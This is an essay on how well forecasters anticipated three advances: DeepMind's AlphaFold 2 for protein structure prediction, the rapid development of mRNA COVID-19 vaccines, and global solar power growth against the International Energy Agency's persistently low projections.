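The 2018 system had much in common with its rivals. It began with an alignment, a set of related sequences with matching positions lined up. Software then calculated statistics on which pairs of positions changed together. From these, a neural network predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids, and a simple optimiser looked for a shape that fitted those distances. DeepMind trained the network to predict the distances accurately, so it could not learn from errors in the final shape.

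In 2020 DeepMind gave few details about AlphaFold2. AlQuraishi (2020) had to reconstruct parts of the system from DeepMind's slides and complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the presentation hardly counted as a methods talk. Lupas and colleagues give a similar account.

AlphaFold 2 also starts with an alignment, along with the known structures of any relatives, but it keeps all the sequences instead of a summary. It processes them with attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The network estimates the distances between amino acids from the sequences, uses the estimate to reweight the sequences, makes a better estimate, and repeats this many times. The full alignment keeps patterns that involve three or more positions, which pairwise statistics lose. The network can also learn to give little weight to sequences that do not belong in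 the alignment. AlQuraishi thought this might be why AlphaFold 2 did well even on proteins with few known relatives.

Another part of the network turns the estimates into atomic positions in three-dimensional space and adjusts them over several rounds. Its design treats a protein as the same object whichever way it faces, so it does not have to learn each orientation separately. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, from the alignment to the finished shape, so training could use errors in the atomic positions to correct every earlier stage.

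Most of AlphaFold 2's ingredients were public by 2018. Experimenters had been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank for decades, and sequence databases were growing exponentially. Attention came from research on language. AlQuraishi and another academic group had built systems that could be trained in one piece, but these didn't use full alignments and couldn't compete with the leading methods. Networks that handle rotation were newer, and a version with attention appeared only shortly before the 2020 contest. Training took 128 of Google's specialised chips several weeks, which AlQuraishi called a lot for a university but unsurprising for the problem.

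### Forecasts on record

The best evidence of what people expected is what they wrote before 2020. In a December 2018 post, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued at AlphaFold's pace, the average score might reach about 85 in two contests, or four years, and the overall fold would then count as solved. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, but he called a solution conceivable within about five years. He thought predicting a shape from one sequence, with no related sequences to compare, could be 20 years away.

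Two other writers extrapolated progress in much the same way. Automatic-ally noted on 21 December 2018 that only about two more steps of AlphaFold's size would take the score to 100. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reliable scores of 85 were about four years away, even at the new pace. Both followed AlQuraishi's analysis or used the same data, so they add little independent evidence.

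AlphaFold 2 passed a score of 85 on the hardest targets after two years instead of the four forecast from the trend line. That error, half the lead time, exceeds the 30 per cent allowed by Mullins's standard. Forecasts from a trend line, unlike schedules, can be too early or too late. The atomic bomb and GPS mostly came later than forecast, but this advance came earlier.

### Reactions and recollections

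Expectations people described after the result are weaker evidence, but they suggest a bigger surprise. In December 2020 AlQuraishi wrote that he had expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s, though he had not said so in the 2018 post. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," he wrote. He rejected the suggestion that he had predicted the result. Days before the announcement, after hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80.

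Lupas and colleagues wrote that no one was prepared for AlphaFold 2. Moult told the conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains and closed the meeting by asking "What now?", according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). In *Folds*, Lorentzen and Jensen quote the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, who said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

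A two-year surprise and a surprise of decades differ partly because people were forecasting different things. AlQuraishi's written forecast was about getting the overall fold right, and the one he remembered was about getting the details right, which he thought much harder. Ramakrishnan was describing many people's views, and nobody seems to have surveyed them at the time. People may also have remembered more pessimism than there was, since everyone was reacting to an astonishing result. AlQuraishi could at least check his memory against two years of his own writing.

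### Could the trend have shown it?

One view is that signs of the 2020 jump were visible by the end of 2018. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hardest targets that year, called the last two contests consecutive "huge transformations" in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*. In 2019 the organisers wrote in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* that the new methods "essentially solve" the prediction of overall folds for proteins with enough known relatives. Couteiral, who joined the field in 2017, credits the breakthrough largely to a decade of slow work on one idea in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. A forecaster who expected the 18-point step to repeat at each contest would have predicted 76 in 2020 and 94 in 2022. The 2020 forecast would have been 11 points below the actual score of 87, and the forecaster would have expected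 a score that high one contest too late.

The other view is that an outsider brought something that no trend in the scores could show. The other teams' results support this. Two years after AlphaFold, with its main ideas published, their best models for the hardest targets still scored below 60. They had improved, though, since Pereira, Simpkin and Hartmann found that the second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018 on high-accuracy modelling. AlQuraishi thought the 2020 runner-up was about where his private forecast for the whole field would have put it. The trend therefore predicted the academic groups' progress fairly well but DeepMind's poorly.

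The best score in a contest can jump when a stronger team enters or when one team improves in private. Outsiders saw CASP scores only every two years, and academic groups kept their methods to themselves between contests. AlQuraishi argued in 2018 that combining the work of two academic groups, each with half of what was needed, could have produced a rival to AlphaFold. DeepMind's team of about ten could share results constantly, but the dozens of academic groups could not.

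By 2020, though, DeepMind was no longer an unknown, and the disagreement is over what a forecaster should have concluded from its first win. AlQuraishi thought people had left the 2018 conference a little too optimistic, because DeepMind could enter the field only once and the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur. The argument was sensible but wrong, because a new team with money, computing power and only two years' experience of the problem still had a lot of room to improve. Outsiders could have given that possibility more weight, but they couldn't see how far the second system had got. They could reasonably have expected correct folds in the early 2020s, with perhaps a small chance of something much better.

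### What is still unsolved

After 2020, forecasters expected DeepMind to keep its lead. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 127 forecasters put the chance of an Alphabet win in 2022 at 90 per cent (*Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction*, 2021). No Alphabet company won, and the winners had built on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released for anyone to use. The biggest advance that year was in predicting complexes, which are several proteins fitted together. The success rate for complexes rose from 31 per cent in 2020 to 90 per cent, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*.

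In the 2024 contest, scores for single proteins hardly improved, because most models were already about as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that at least one team got the overall fold right for every protein. Other problems were much harder, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, almost every model was poor unless someone had already solved a similar structure. The researchers think the main reason is the shortage of RNA structures to train on. Models of antibodies attached to their targets were poor in three of eight cases, probably because an antibody and its target do not evolve together and so leave no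 matching changes in their sequences. Teams also predicted poorly how tightly a drug molecule would bind, even when they were given the experimental structure.

Many proteins also switch between several shapes, and some have regions with no fixed shape. Kahn reports that about 36 per cent of AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with 73 per cent for the bacterium *E. coli*. AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery is still unclear. Lorentzen and Jensen doubt that AlphaFold will make a fundamental difference, because a missing protein structure is rarely the main obstacle to a new drug.

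Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected further progress soon, some of it by the 2026 contest. The organisers designed that contest around the areas where deep learning still fails, according to CASP (2026), and began presenting the results in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their models. Mao and Yang give rankings but no scores, so their report doesn't show whether the plateau of 2024 has ended.

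Predictions are also becoming cheaper and more widely available. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf) described an open atlas of structures predicted by a newer system, ESMFold2. General-purpose AI agents can now attempt the task too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that leading coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases their accuracy fell sharply, and when choosing among several attempts, they picked the better one barely more often than chance.

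## mRNA vaccines, thirty slow years and eleven fast months

In November 2020, three weeks before DeepMind's protein result surprised biologists, the American drug company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech reported that their COVID-19 vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. US regulators authorised it on 11 December, exactly eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken four years to develop. Yet researchers had proposed using messenger RNA as a medicine in the late 1980s, and for three decades no mRNA vaccine reached the market.

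### How an mRNA vaccine works

A cell stores its genes as DNA in its nucleus. To make a protein, it copies the gene for that protein into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA, or mRNA, and machinery outside the nucleus uses the copy to assemble the protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers a copy of one viral gene. The person's cells make the viral protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The vaccine contains no virus, so it can't cause the disease.

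Makers of traditional vaccines grow a weakened or inactivated virus in large vats of cells, which takes months. A laboratory that knows the gene it wants can synthesise mRNA in a few hours, according to the American think tank IFP, and can switch to a different virus by changing the sequence.

Two obstacles held the method back. The first was the immune system, which treats RNA from outside the cell as a sign of infection. Sensors called Toll-like receptors detect the RNA and set off inflammation. According to the review *mRNA-based therapies*, this response kills treated cells and so limits how much protein they make. The second obstacle was delivery. Heat and common enzymes destroy mRNA, and it does not easily cross the fatty membrane around a cell.

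### How researchers removed the obstacles

In 1978 researchers put isolated mRNA into mammalian cells, and the cells made the protein it encoded. From 1984 researchers could make mRNA for any protein in a test tube, as the biochemist Katalin Karikó recalls in *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025). In 1989 Robert Malone and colleagues used fatty droplets to carry mRNA into cells. Soon afterwards Jon Wolff's group injected bare mRNA into the muscles of mice, at first only as a comparison for mRNA in droplets, and the mice made the protein even without the droplets. *Recruiting In Vitro Transcribed mRNA against Cancer Immunotherapy* recounts both experiments.

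Karikó worked on mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania without winning grants, moving to whichever laboratory would pay for the research. In 1997 she met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a copying machine, according to *The forerunners and successful partnerships behind the BioNTech mRNA vaccine*. In 2005 they published a way to avoid the immune reaction to mRNA. They replaced uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly different form called pseudouridine. *RNA-triggered innate immunity* gives two reasons this works. Enzymes inside the cell normally cut foreign RNA into pieces that trigger immune sensors, and pseudouridine interferes with the cutting. It also stops the RNA from binding directly to two of the sensors.

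Few people noticed the paper. Leading journals had turned it down, and over the next several years Karikó and Weissman were invited to speak about it only twice. At Harvard, Luigi Warren struggled with the same problem in 2007 and 2008 and nearly gave up before someone from a nearby laboratory mentioned Karikó and Weissman's work. The pair won the Nobel Prize for it in 2023.

Lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that protect the RNA and carry it through the cell membrane, solved the delivery problem. Moderna, an American company founded in 2010 to make many kinds of drugs from mRNA, switched its focus to vaccines in 2013 and greatly improved the particles. In 2018 US regulators approved the first drug to use such particles. It treats a rare nerve disease with a different type of RNA.

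A coronavirus vaccine also needed the right protein. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and antibodies work best against its original shape. In 2017 researchers working on MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, reported that changing two of the spike's amino acids held it in that shape. Moderna was developing a MERS vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so when a new coronavirus appeared, the partners already knew which protein to use and how to stabilise it.

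The first human trials were disappointing. The German company CureVac tested a rabies vaccine that did not use lipid nanoparticles. It worked poorly with an ordinary needle and somewhat better with a needle-free device, but the antibodies faded within a year. A later version used only one microgram of RNA per dose. In 2016 an article in *Nature Biotechnology* compared Moderna with Theranos, the discredited blood-testing company, and in October 2019 BioNTech's first share sale raised little more than half of what the company wanted. By early 2020 Moderna had nine vaccines in trials, but nobody had a licensed product.

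### The timetable

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genome |
| Late February | Moderna's first doses reach NIH, 42 days after the genome |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 27 July | Moderna starts its final-stage trial |
| 9 November | Pfizer reports over 90 per cent efficacy |
| 11 December | US regulators authorise Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |

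The dates from January to November come from *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*, a White House transcript, Jacobson (2020) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*.

The time saved came from three sources. Design took weeks because of earlier work on MERS. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally takes about a year to review a vaccine, authorised Pfizer's three weeks after the company applied. Emergency authorisation also requires less long-term data than full approval, which came only in August 2021.

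Other stages overlapped. A company normally tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands, and waits months between phases for reviews and permissions. On 2 March, before anyone had received a dose, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told the White House that the company was already making material for its second phase. Moderna's final trial began a little over four months after its first injection and enrolled about 30,000 people. Pfizer's enrolled more than 40,000.

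*How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson, 2020), published in The New York Times, reported that vaccine factories usually take about five years to build. Companies rarely build one for a vaccine that may fail. Operation Warp Speed, an American programme with about 18 billion dollars, funded manufacturing before the results were in. It also backed several types of vaccine at once, as the Manhattan Project had pursued both uranium and plutonium. Bill Gates said his foundation would fund factories for seven vaccines even though it would choose two at most. With this approach, a failed vaccine would waste money but not delay the others.

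### Why a bad epidemic gave a quick answer

An efficacy trial has to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Usually half receive the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers compare the number of cases in each group. Suppose there are N volunteers, a fraction r of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share E of cases. Then

cases per month = (N/2) × r × (2 − E)

If a vaccine trial has 40,000 volunteers, half of them given a placebo, and 0.5 per cent of the placebo group falls ill each month, a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of cases will leave 110 cases a month across both groups. A trial that needs 150 cases would then take about six weeks. At a tenth of that infection rate, it would take almost 14 months. Pfizer's trial saw roughly the higher rate.

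A lack of cases had stopped earlier work on coronavirus vaccines. SARS, which broke out in 2002, died away before a vaccine could get through trials, and MERS caused too few cases to keep developers funded (Akpan, 2020, *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*). In April 2020 nobody could be sure that COVID-19 would not subside in the same way, and Thompson warned that testing would slow down if it did.

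### What officials and companies expected

On 26 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute for infectious diseases, said at a briefing that a vaccine would be of no use in the epidemic for "about a year to a year and a half" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2020). He repeated the estimate at a meeting on 2 March, when President Trump seemed to think a vaccine might be ready in a couple of months. Counted from that meeting, Fauci's estimate meant a vaccine would become useful between March and September 2021.

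Authorisation came after a little over nine months, earlier than the forecast window. But if the forecast was for a vaccine available to the general public, it was right, because every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021, about four months after the first authorisation. Forecasts of "a vaccine" in 2020 often didn't make clear whether they referred to authorisation or general availability.

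The companies' forecasts varied with their technology. At the same March meeting, Sanofi, which planned to use an established protein method, expected to need a year to reach human trials. In late April Moderna said it could have a vaccine for front-line workers by the end of the year, and it did. Oxford University's researchers hoped for emergency use by September, but Britain did not authorise their vaccine until 30 December. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist quoted by Thompson, warned that companies wrote such announcements for their shareholders. That was a good reason for caution, but outsiders who ignored the companies' schedules missed useful information.

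### The survey of vaccine experts

The most careful survey of expert opinion is Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. A team led by Jonathan Kimmelman at McGill University invited 72 vaccine specialists, and 28 replied between 23 June and 5 July 2020. They had a median of 25 years' experience. Twenty worked in universities, six in industry and two in government, and most were Canadian. The researchers asked each for a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three events. Kish (2020), in *McGill-CMU Study*, reported the typical answers:

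| Event | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine in the US or Canada | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine in the US or Canada | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 |

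The experts' best guesses were too late by about 35 to 50 per cent of the lead time, so they fail Mullins's 30 per cent standard, though he designed it for forecasts of ten years or more. Their ranges were also too narrow. All three events came before the typical expert's soonest date, which should rarely happen, although the events were closely linked and so count as little more than one miss.

The same team put the questions to 1,015 Americans and 1,049 Canadians, most of whom had no special knowledge. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022), the median American expected a vaccine for the public in August 2021 and the median Canadian in September, slightly earlier than the experts did. About 38 per cent of the lay answers were earlier than the experts' soonest date. The researchers saw these as a sign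 that the public was out of step with the experts, but on that question the early answers were closer to the truth. Some came from people who thought a vaccine already existed, so they are weak evidence that the public knew better.

### Forecasting platforms

Professional forecasters were even more pessimistic in the spring. On 27 May forecasters at the company Good Judgment gave a 9 per cent chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). The British magazine UnHerd followed forecasts of whether the United States would approve a vaccine and have enough doses for 25 million people by that April. Forecasters put the chance at 5 per cent in late April and 49 per cent a few months later. This happened in early February 2021, if emergency authorisation counts as approval.

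UnHerd's article defends the change, arguing that forecasts should rise after each successful trial phase because approval becomes more likely. That is true, but a rise this large is suspicious. Well-calibrated forecasts can't be expected to drift upwards, because they already include any foreseeable rise. A 5 per cent forecast should therefore reach 49 per cent no more than about one time in ten (5 divided by 49). So either the news between April and the autumn was unusually good or the April forecast was too low. The evidence below suggests some of both.

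In July 2020, traders on prediction markets still thought a vaccine was unlikely that year. Kahn (2020), in *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?*, found that traders on Hypermind, a French prediction market, put the chance of FDA approval in 2020 at just under a third, up from under a fifth before Moderna published its first results. Traders on another market, Prediki, put the chance of mass production before January at a fifth. Pictet, a Swiss asset manager, had told clients in June that the chance of a vaccine by the end of the year was 80 per cent, and Kahn suggested that the investors were probably wrong. The investors turned out to be closer, unless "approval" means full approval, which came in August 2021.

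In the Metaculus question *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, 138 forecasters estimated when 10 million people would have received a vaccine. Their median estimate was September 2021, with a 50% interval from March 2021 to June 2022. Vaccinations reached 10 million people on 30 January 2021.

The most useful public forecast may have been UnHerd's, written before October 2020. It gave a 58 per cent chance that enough approved doses for 25 million Americans would be available between October 2020 and March 2021, with February the most likely month. But the final trials were already well under way, so it had a much shorter lead time than the forecasts made in spring.

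### Why the historical average misled

Most press estimates in the spring of 2020 of how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take were based on past vaccines. Akpan and Thompson cited the four-year record for mumps, and Jacobson gave the usual time as 10 to 15 years. To show how much faster the world needed to go, the health advocacy group AVAC published a graphic in which a vaccine arrived in May 2036 on a conventional timetable. Hotez correctly told Akpan that 12 to 18 months would be "absolutely unprecedented", but added that new technology and enough money might make it possible.

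Past development times were a poor guide because developers had spent much of them waiting for grants, for permission to start the next phase, for enough volunteers to fall ill, and for a factory. In 2020 governments could pay to remove most of these waits. Work on SARS and MERS had also already identified the spike protein as the target, so a fair count of the development time would begin years before January 2020.

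The failure rate misled people too. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from that August, gives the share of drug and vaccine candidates that fail at each stage as 30 per cent in phase 1, 69 per cent in phase 2, 42 per cent in phase 3 and 15 per cent at approval. Multiplying the survivors gives

0.70 × 0.31 × 0.58 × 0.85 ≈ 0.11

About one candidate in nine succeeds, which is discouraging for a single company, but in mid-July at least 22 vaccines were in human trials. If each had an independent one-in-nine chance, there was about a 92 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. The chances were not independent, because most of the leading candidates used the same spike protein and would have failed together if it had been the wrong target. Even so, the failure rate of a typical candidate was a poor guide to whether any vaccine would work, which was the question that mattered.

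Better-informed forecasters also looked at the virus. HIV mutates so fast, and the body so rarely clears it, that four decades of work had produced no vaccine. The new coronavirus mutated slowly, and most patients recovered, which showed that the immune system could clear it. By July forecasters knew that the leading vaccines produced antibodies without serious side effects, and that the virus was still spreading widely enough for quick trials.

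### Forecasts of how well it would work

Forecasters underestimated the vaccines' efficacy more clearly than their speed. The 28 experts' median estimates were a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would find the vaccine had no benefit or did harm, and a 30 per cent chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive the FDA's most serious safety warning. For the general public the figures were 55 and 59 per cent. In a survey of doctors, *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23 per cent thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

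In June the FDA had set 50 per cent efficacy as the minimum it would accept. In the final trial analyses, Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of COVID-19 cases and Moderna's about 94 per cent.

*COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) combined expert interviews with a model of the whole field, and estimated a 50 per cent chance of approval by a strict regulator by the end of April 2021 and 85 per cent by the end of that year. Robert van Exan had told Thompson in April 2020 that even 2021 or 2022 was "very optimistic", so at least one expert had become much more hopeful within a few months. The group's largest error was on production. It expected that making enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff would probably take more than a year after approval, but people around the world had received 100 million doses by early February 2021.

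Most of the experts interviewed also thought that the first vaccines would not be good enough to end the pandemic on their own. That was too pessimistic as a forecast of the trial results, but better as a forecast of what followed, because protection against infection faded and new variants spread among vaccinated people.

Scepticism about mRNA was common among the experts whom officials consulted, but it was not universal. IFP reports that some experts told economists advising the White House that a role for mRNA was fanciful, and that many considered Oxford's vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the gene, the better prospect. But the 1,000 or so virus researchers surveyed in May for *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* named Oxford's vaccine and Moderna's mRNA vaccine as the two most promising, and most expected a vaccine within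 18 months.

### Was money the limit?

IFP argues that the main reason mRNA vaccines did not arrive earlier was a lack of money, not knowledge. This argument is strong for the later years. NIH and other funders refused grants for the research that led to the 2005 paper. Karikó and Weissman's own company closed in 2009 after failing to agree a licence for their invention, and the university later licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier for $300,000. Large drug firms avoided vaccines because margins were low and an epidemic could end before the product was ready. When governments spent billions in 2020, the remaining manufacturing problems took only months to solve.

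Spending in 2020 produced a vaccine quickly only because researchers had already made the discoveries it relied on. A government that had spent 18 billion dollars in 2000 would have had no modified RNA, much weaker lipid particles and no stabilised spike protein. More money might have brought those discoveries forward, but nobody could have said by how much, since researchers did not know in advance that changing one of RNA's building blocks would weaken the immune reaction to it. HIV vaccine research shows that decades of well-funded work can fail when the biology is hard enough.

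CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine offers a rough test of whether knowledge still mattered. It had government money, lipid particles and the stabilised spike, but its RNA lacked Karikó and Weissman's modification. In 2021 its trial found an efficacy of only 48 per cent. New variants had spread by then and the dose was low, so the missing modification may not be the only reason for the low efficacy. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge no longer mattered.

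In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, vaccine leaders ranked poor financial returns as the biggest barrier to vaccines in general, with lack of knowledge about the pathogen also near the top. IFP itself accepts that doubts about mRNA were reasonable given what people knew. For mRNA vaccines, knowledge was probably the main limit until about 2005, and money became steadily more important afterwards. A well-funded programme might have produced an mRNA vaccine several years before 2020, though probably not decades before.

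### Since the pandemic

Other mRNA vaccines have arrived since, but none as quickly as those developed in 2020, which suggests that money and a finished method are not enough. US regulators approved Moderna's vaccine for RSV, a common lung infection, in 2024. In October 2025 the company's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, which can harm unborn babies, failed its final trial.

Flu is the clearest comparison, because scientists knew the virus well and Moderna had money and factories. The company gave its flu vaccine to the first volunteers in July 2021, and the FDA approved it five years later, on 5 August 2026. In people aged 50 to 64, it led to 27 per cent fewer confirmed cases than the standard vaccine, according to ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026). Detecting a difference that small takes far more cases than detecting the difference between a 95 per cent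 effective vaccine and a placebo, and researchers also have to wait for winter to test flu vaccines.

Politics added to the delay for Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the application, then reversed itself a week later, after Moderna agreed to run another study. In June, Kansteiner (2026) reported in *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot* that the agency's review looked favourable. Its outside advisers then backed the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Approval for people over 65 depends on a further trial.

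The U.S. government, which took on much of the financial risk in 2020, has also withdrawn support. In 2025 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine development. Cameron (2026), in *U.S. approves Moderna's mRNA vaccine for flu*, called the approval a sea change for the administration, but experts quoted in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* cautioned that it did not mean the government had embraced the technology.

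Moderna can still make and distribute its mRNA flu vaccine in two to three months, whereas other manufacturers have to start about six months before the season. But Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, lists the timing of strain selection among the factors that could limit the vaccine's impact. If health authorities keep choosing each season's strains six months ahead, Moderna gains little from being faster.

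## Solar power, a steady trend that official forecasts kept missing

Forecasters of solar power had decades of public price and sales records for the technology itself, while forecasters of the COVID-19 vaccine had to reason from older vaccines developed under very different conditions. Solar prices fell at a fairly constant rate, and no single breakthrough explains the fall. Yet for well over a decade the best-known official projections of how much solar power the world would install were too low, some by a factor of ten or more.

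### Prices and installations

Makers sell solar panels, or modules, by the watt of output in full sun. Farmer and Lafond give the price in 1956 as $256 a watt, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. Two years later panels powered the American satellite Vanguard I, their first practical use. By 2013 a watt cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less. The price fell by an average of 13 per cent a year over those 57 years, and the rate since 1980 was about 10 per cent.

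The trend was regular but not smooth. Prices strayed far from it in the early 2000s. Farmer and Lafond put the volatility at 0.15 a year, compared with about 0.10 on their fitted line for a technology improving at this speed.

Prices have kept falling since 2013, though they now differ widely by region. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives an average of €0.114 a watt in Europe in September 2026, or about 13 US cents. The American median in October was 38.5 cents, up 35 per cent in three months as buyers prepared for new import rules. From 4 December these rules set a minimum price of 38 cents for imported modules and add a 15 per cent tariff. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports from the International Renewable Energy Agency that the cost of building solar projects also fell, by 88 per cent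 between 2010 and 2025.

Installations grew even faster than prices fell. The world added about 50 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of solar capacity in 2015. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025 (pv magazine, *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025*, 2026). Other counts for 2025 range from 605 to 655 GW, partly because some organisations count the panels' peak output and others count the smaller output that reaches the grid. Jäger-Waldau (2026) puts total capacity at the end of that year at 2,953 GW. Solar supplied more than 8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

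### Twenty years of low projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, collects the solar figures from the 2002 to 2010 editions. Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, but its figures are easy to check against the published outlooks. The 2018 figure below comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2025 figure comes from Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030*. The outcomes for 2025 and 2026 are the IEA's latest numbers.

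| Edition | Projected additions | Outcome so far | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 | 10 to 50 times too low |
| 2018 | Decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 | Correct only if additions fall 86 per cent in ten years |
| 2025 | About 540 GW a year to 2035 | 634 GW in 2025; 547 GW expected in 2026 | 15 per cent too low for 2025; about right for 2026 |

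The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted each year's projection against actual additions, and his chart explains most of these errors. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, in each edition's main scenario, the agency started from the latest figure for yearly additions and held additions nearly constant. A year later, additions had grown, so the agency raised the starting point and projected another nearly flat line.

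A flat line for annual additions implies that percentage growth slows immediately. Suppose the world has 1,000 GW of solar capacity and adds 100 GW a year. Capacity grows by 10 per cent in the first year, but by only 5 per cent once the total reaches 2,000 GW. The IEA was therefore projecting, year after year, that solar's rapid growth was about to end.

### "None of which is a forecast"

The agency answers that critics misread its outlooks. IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) describes the outlook as a set of scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Two of the three main scenarios project forward from set starting conditions. The Current Policies Scenario counts only laws and regulations already in force, and the Stated Policies Scenario also counts policies that governments have put forward but not yet adopted. The third scenario works backwards from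 the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. According to Solar Daily, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said in 2025 that it offered several scenarios because of political and economic uncertainty and differing views about the future of energy.

This defence has some merit. A projection based on today's policies can't include a subsidy introduced three years later, so if governments keep strengthening their support for solar, such projections will be too low even if the model is perfect.

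But changes in policy probably don't explain errors this large. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to pv magazine. Those projections used the same kind of scenarios, so the use of scenarios alone doesn't explain the solar errors. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the scenarios with the most ambitious policies vastly underestimated solar. Unearthed points out that people outside the renewables business often take the agency's scenarios at face value, whatever the agency intends.

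Companies that do sell forecasts made similar mistakes. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. SolarPower Europe's figures imply that the world added about 595 GW in 2024, almost five times as much. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021 and two years later raised that range to 160 to 209 GW.

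### What a trend line would have given

Additions rose from about 50 GW in 2015 to about 135 GW in 2020, or 22 per cent a year. Extending that growth would have given a forecast of about 300 GW for 2024, which is only half the actual figure but much closer than Wood Mackenzie's forecast. The calculation is rough, since it mixes counts from different organisations and uses only two data points, but no reasonable choice of points from those years would have produced a flat forecast.

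The surprise therefore came mainly from the forecasters' method. The data were public and showed years of continued growth. Forecasters needed no private information about solar factories, whereas DeepMind's rivals could not see its second system. The forecasters needed a reason to expect growth to stop at once, and after several editions had erred in the same direction, they had evidence that their reason was wrong.

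Trend lines, by contrast, can badly overestimate growth. Extending the average growth between 2015 and 2025, about 30 per cent a year, gives 860 GW of new solar capacity for 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that in November the IEA expected 547 GW and BloombergNEF 556 GW. The IEA calls this the first fall in over a decade. China, which installed more than half of the 2025 total, stopped paying fixed prices for new solar power in June 2025. Developers there must now sell at market prices, which have collapsed around midday in provinces with a lot of solar.

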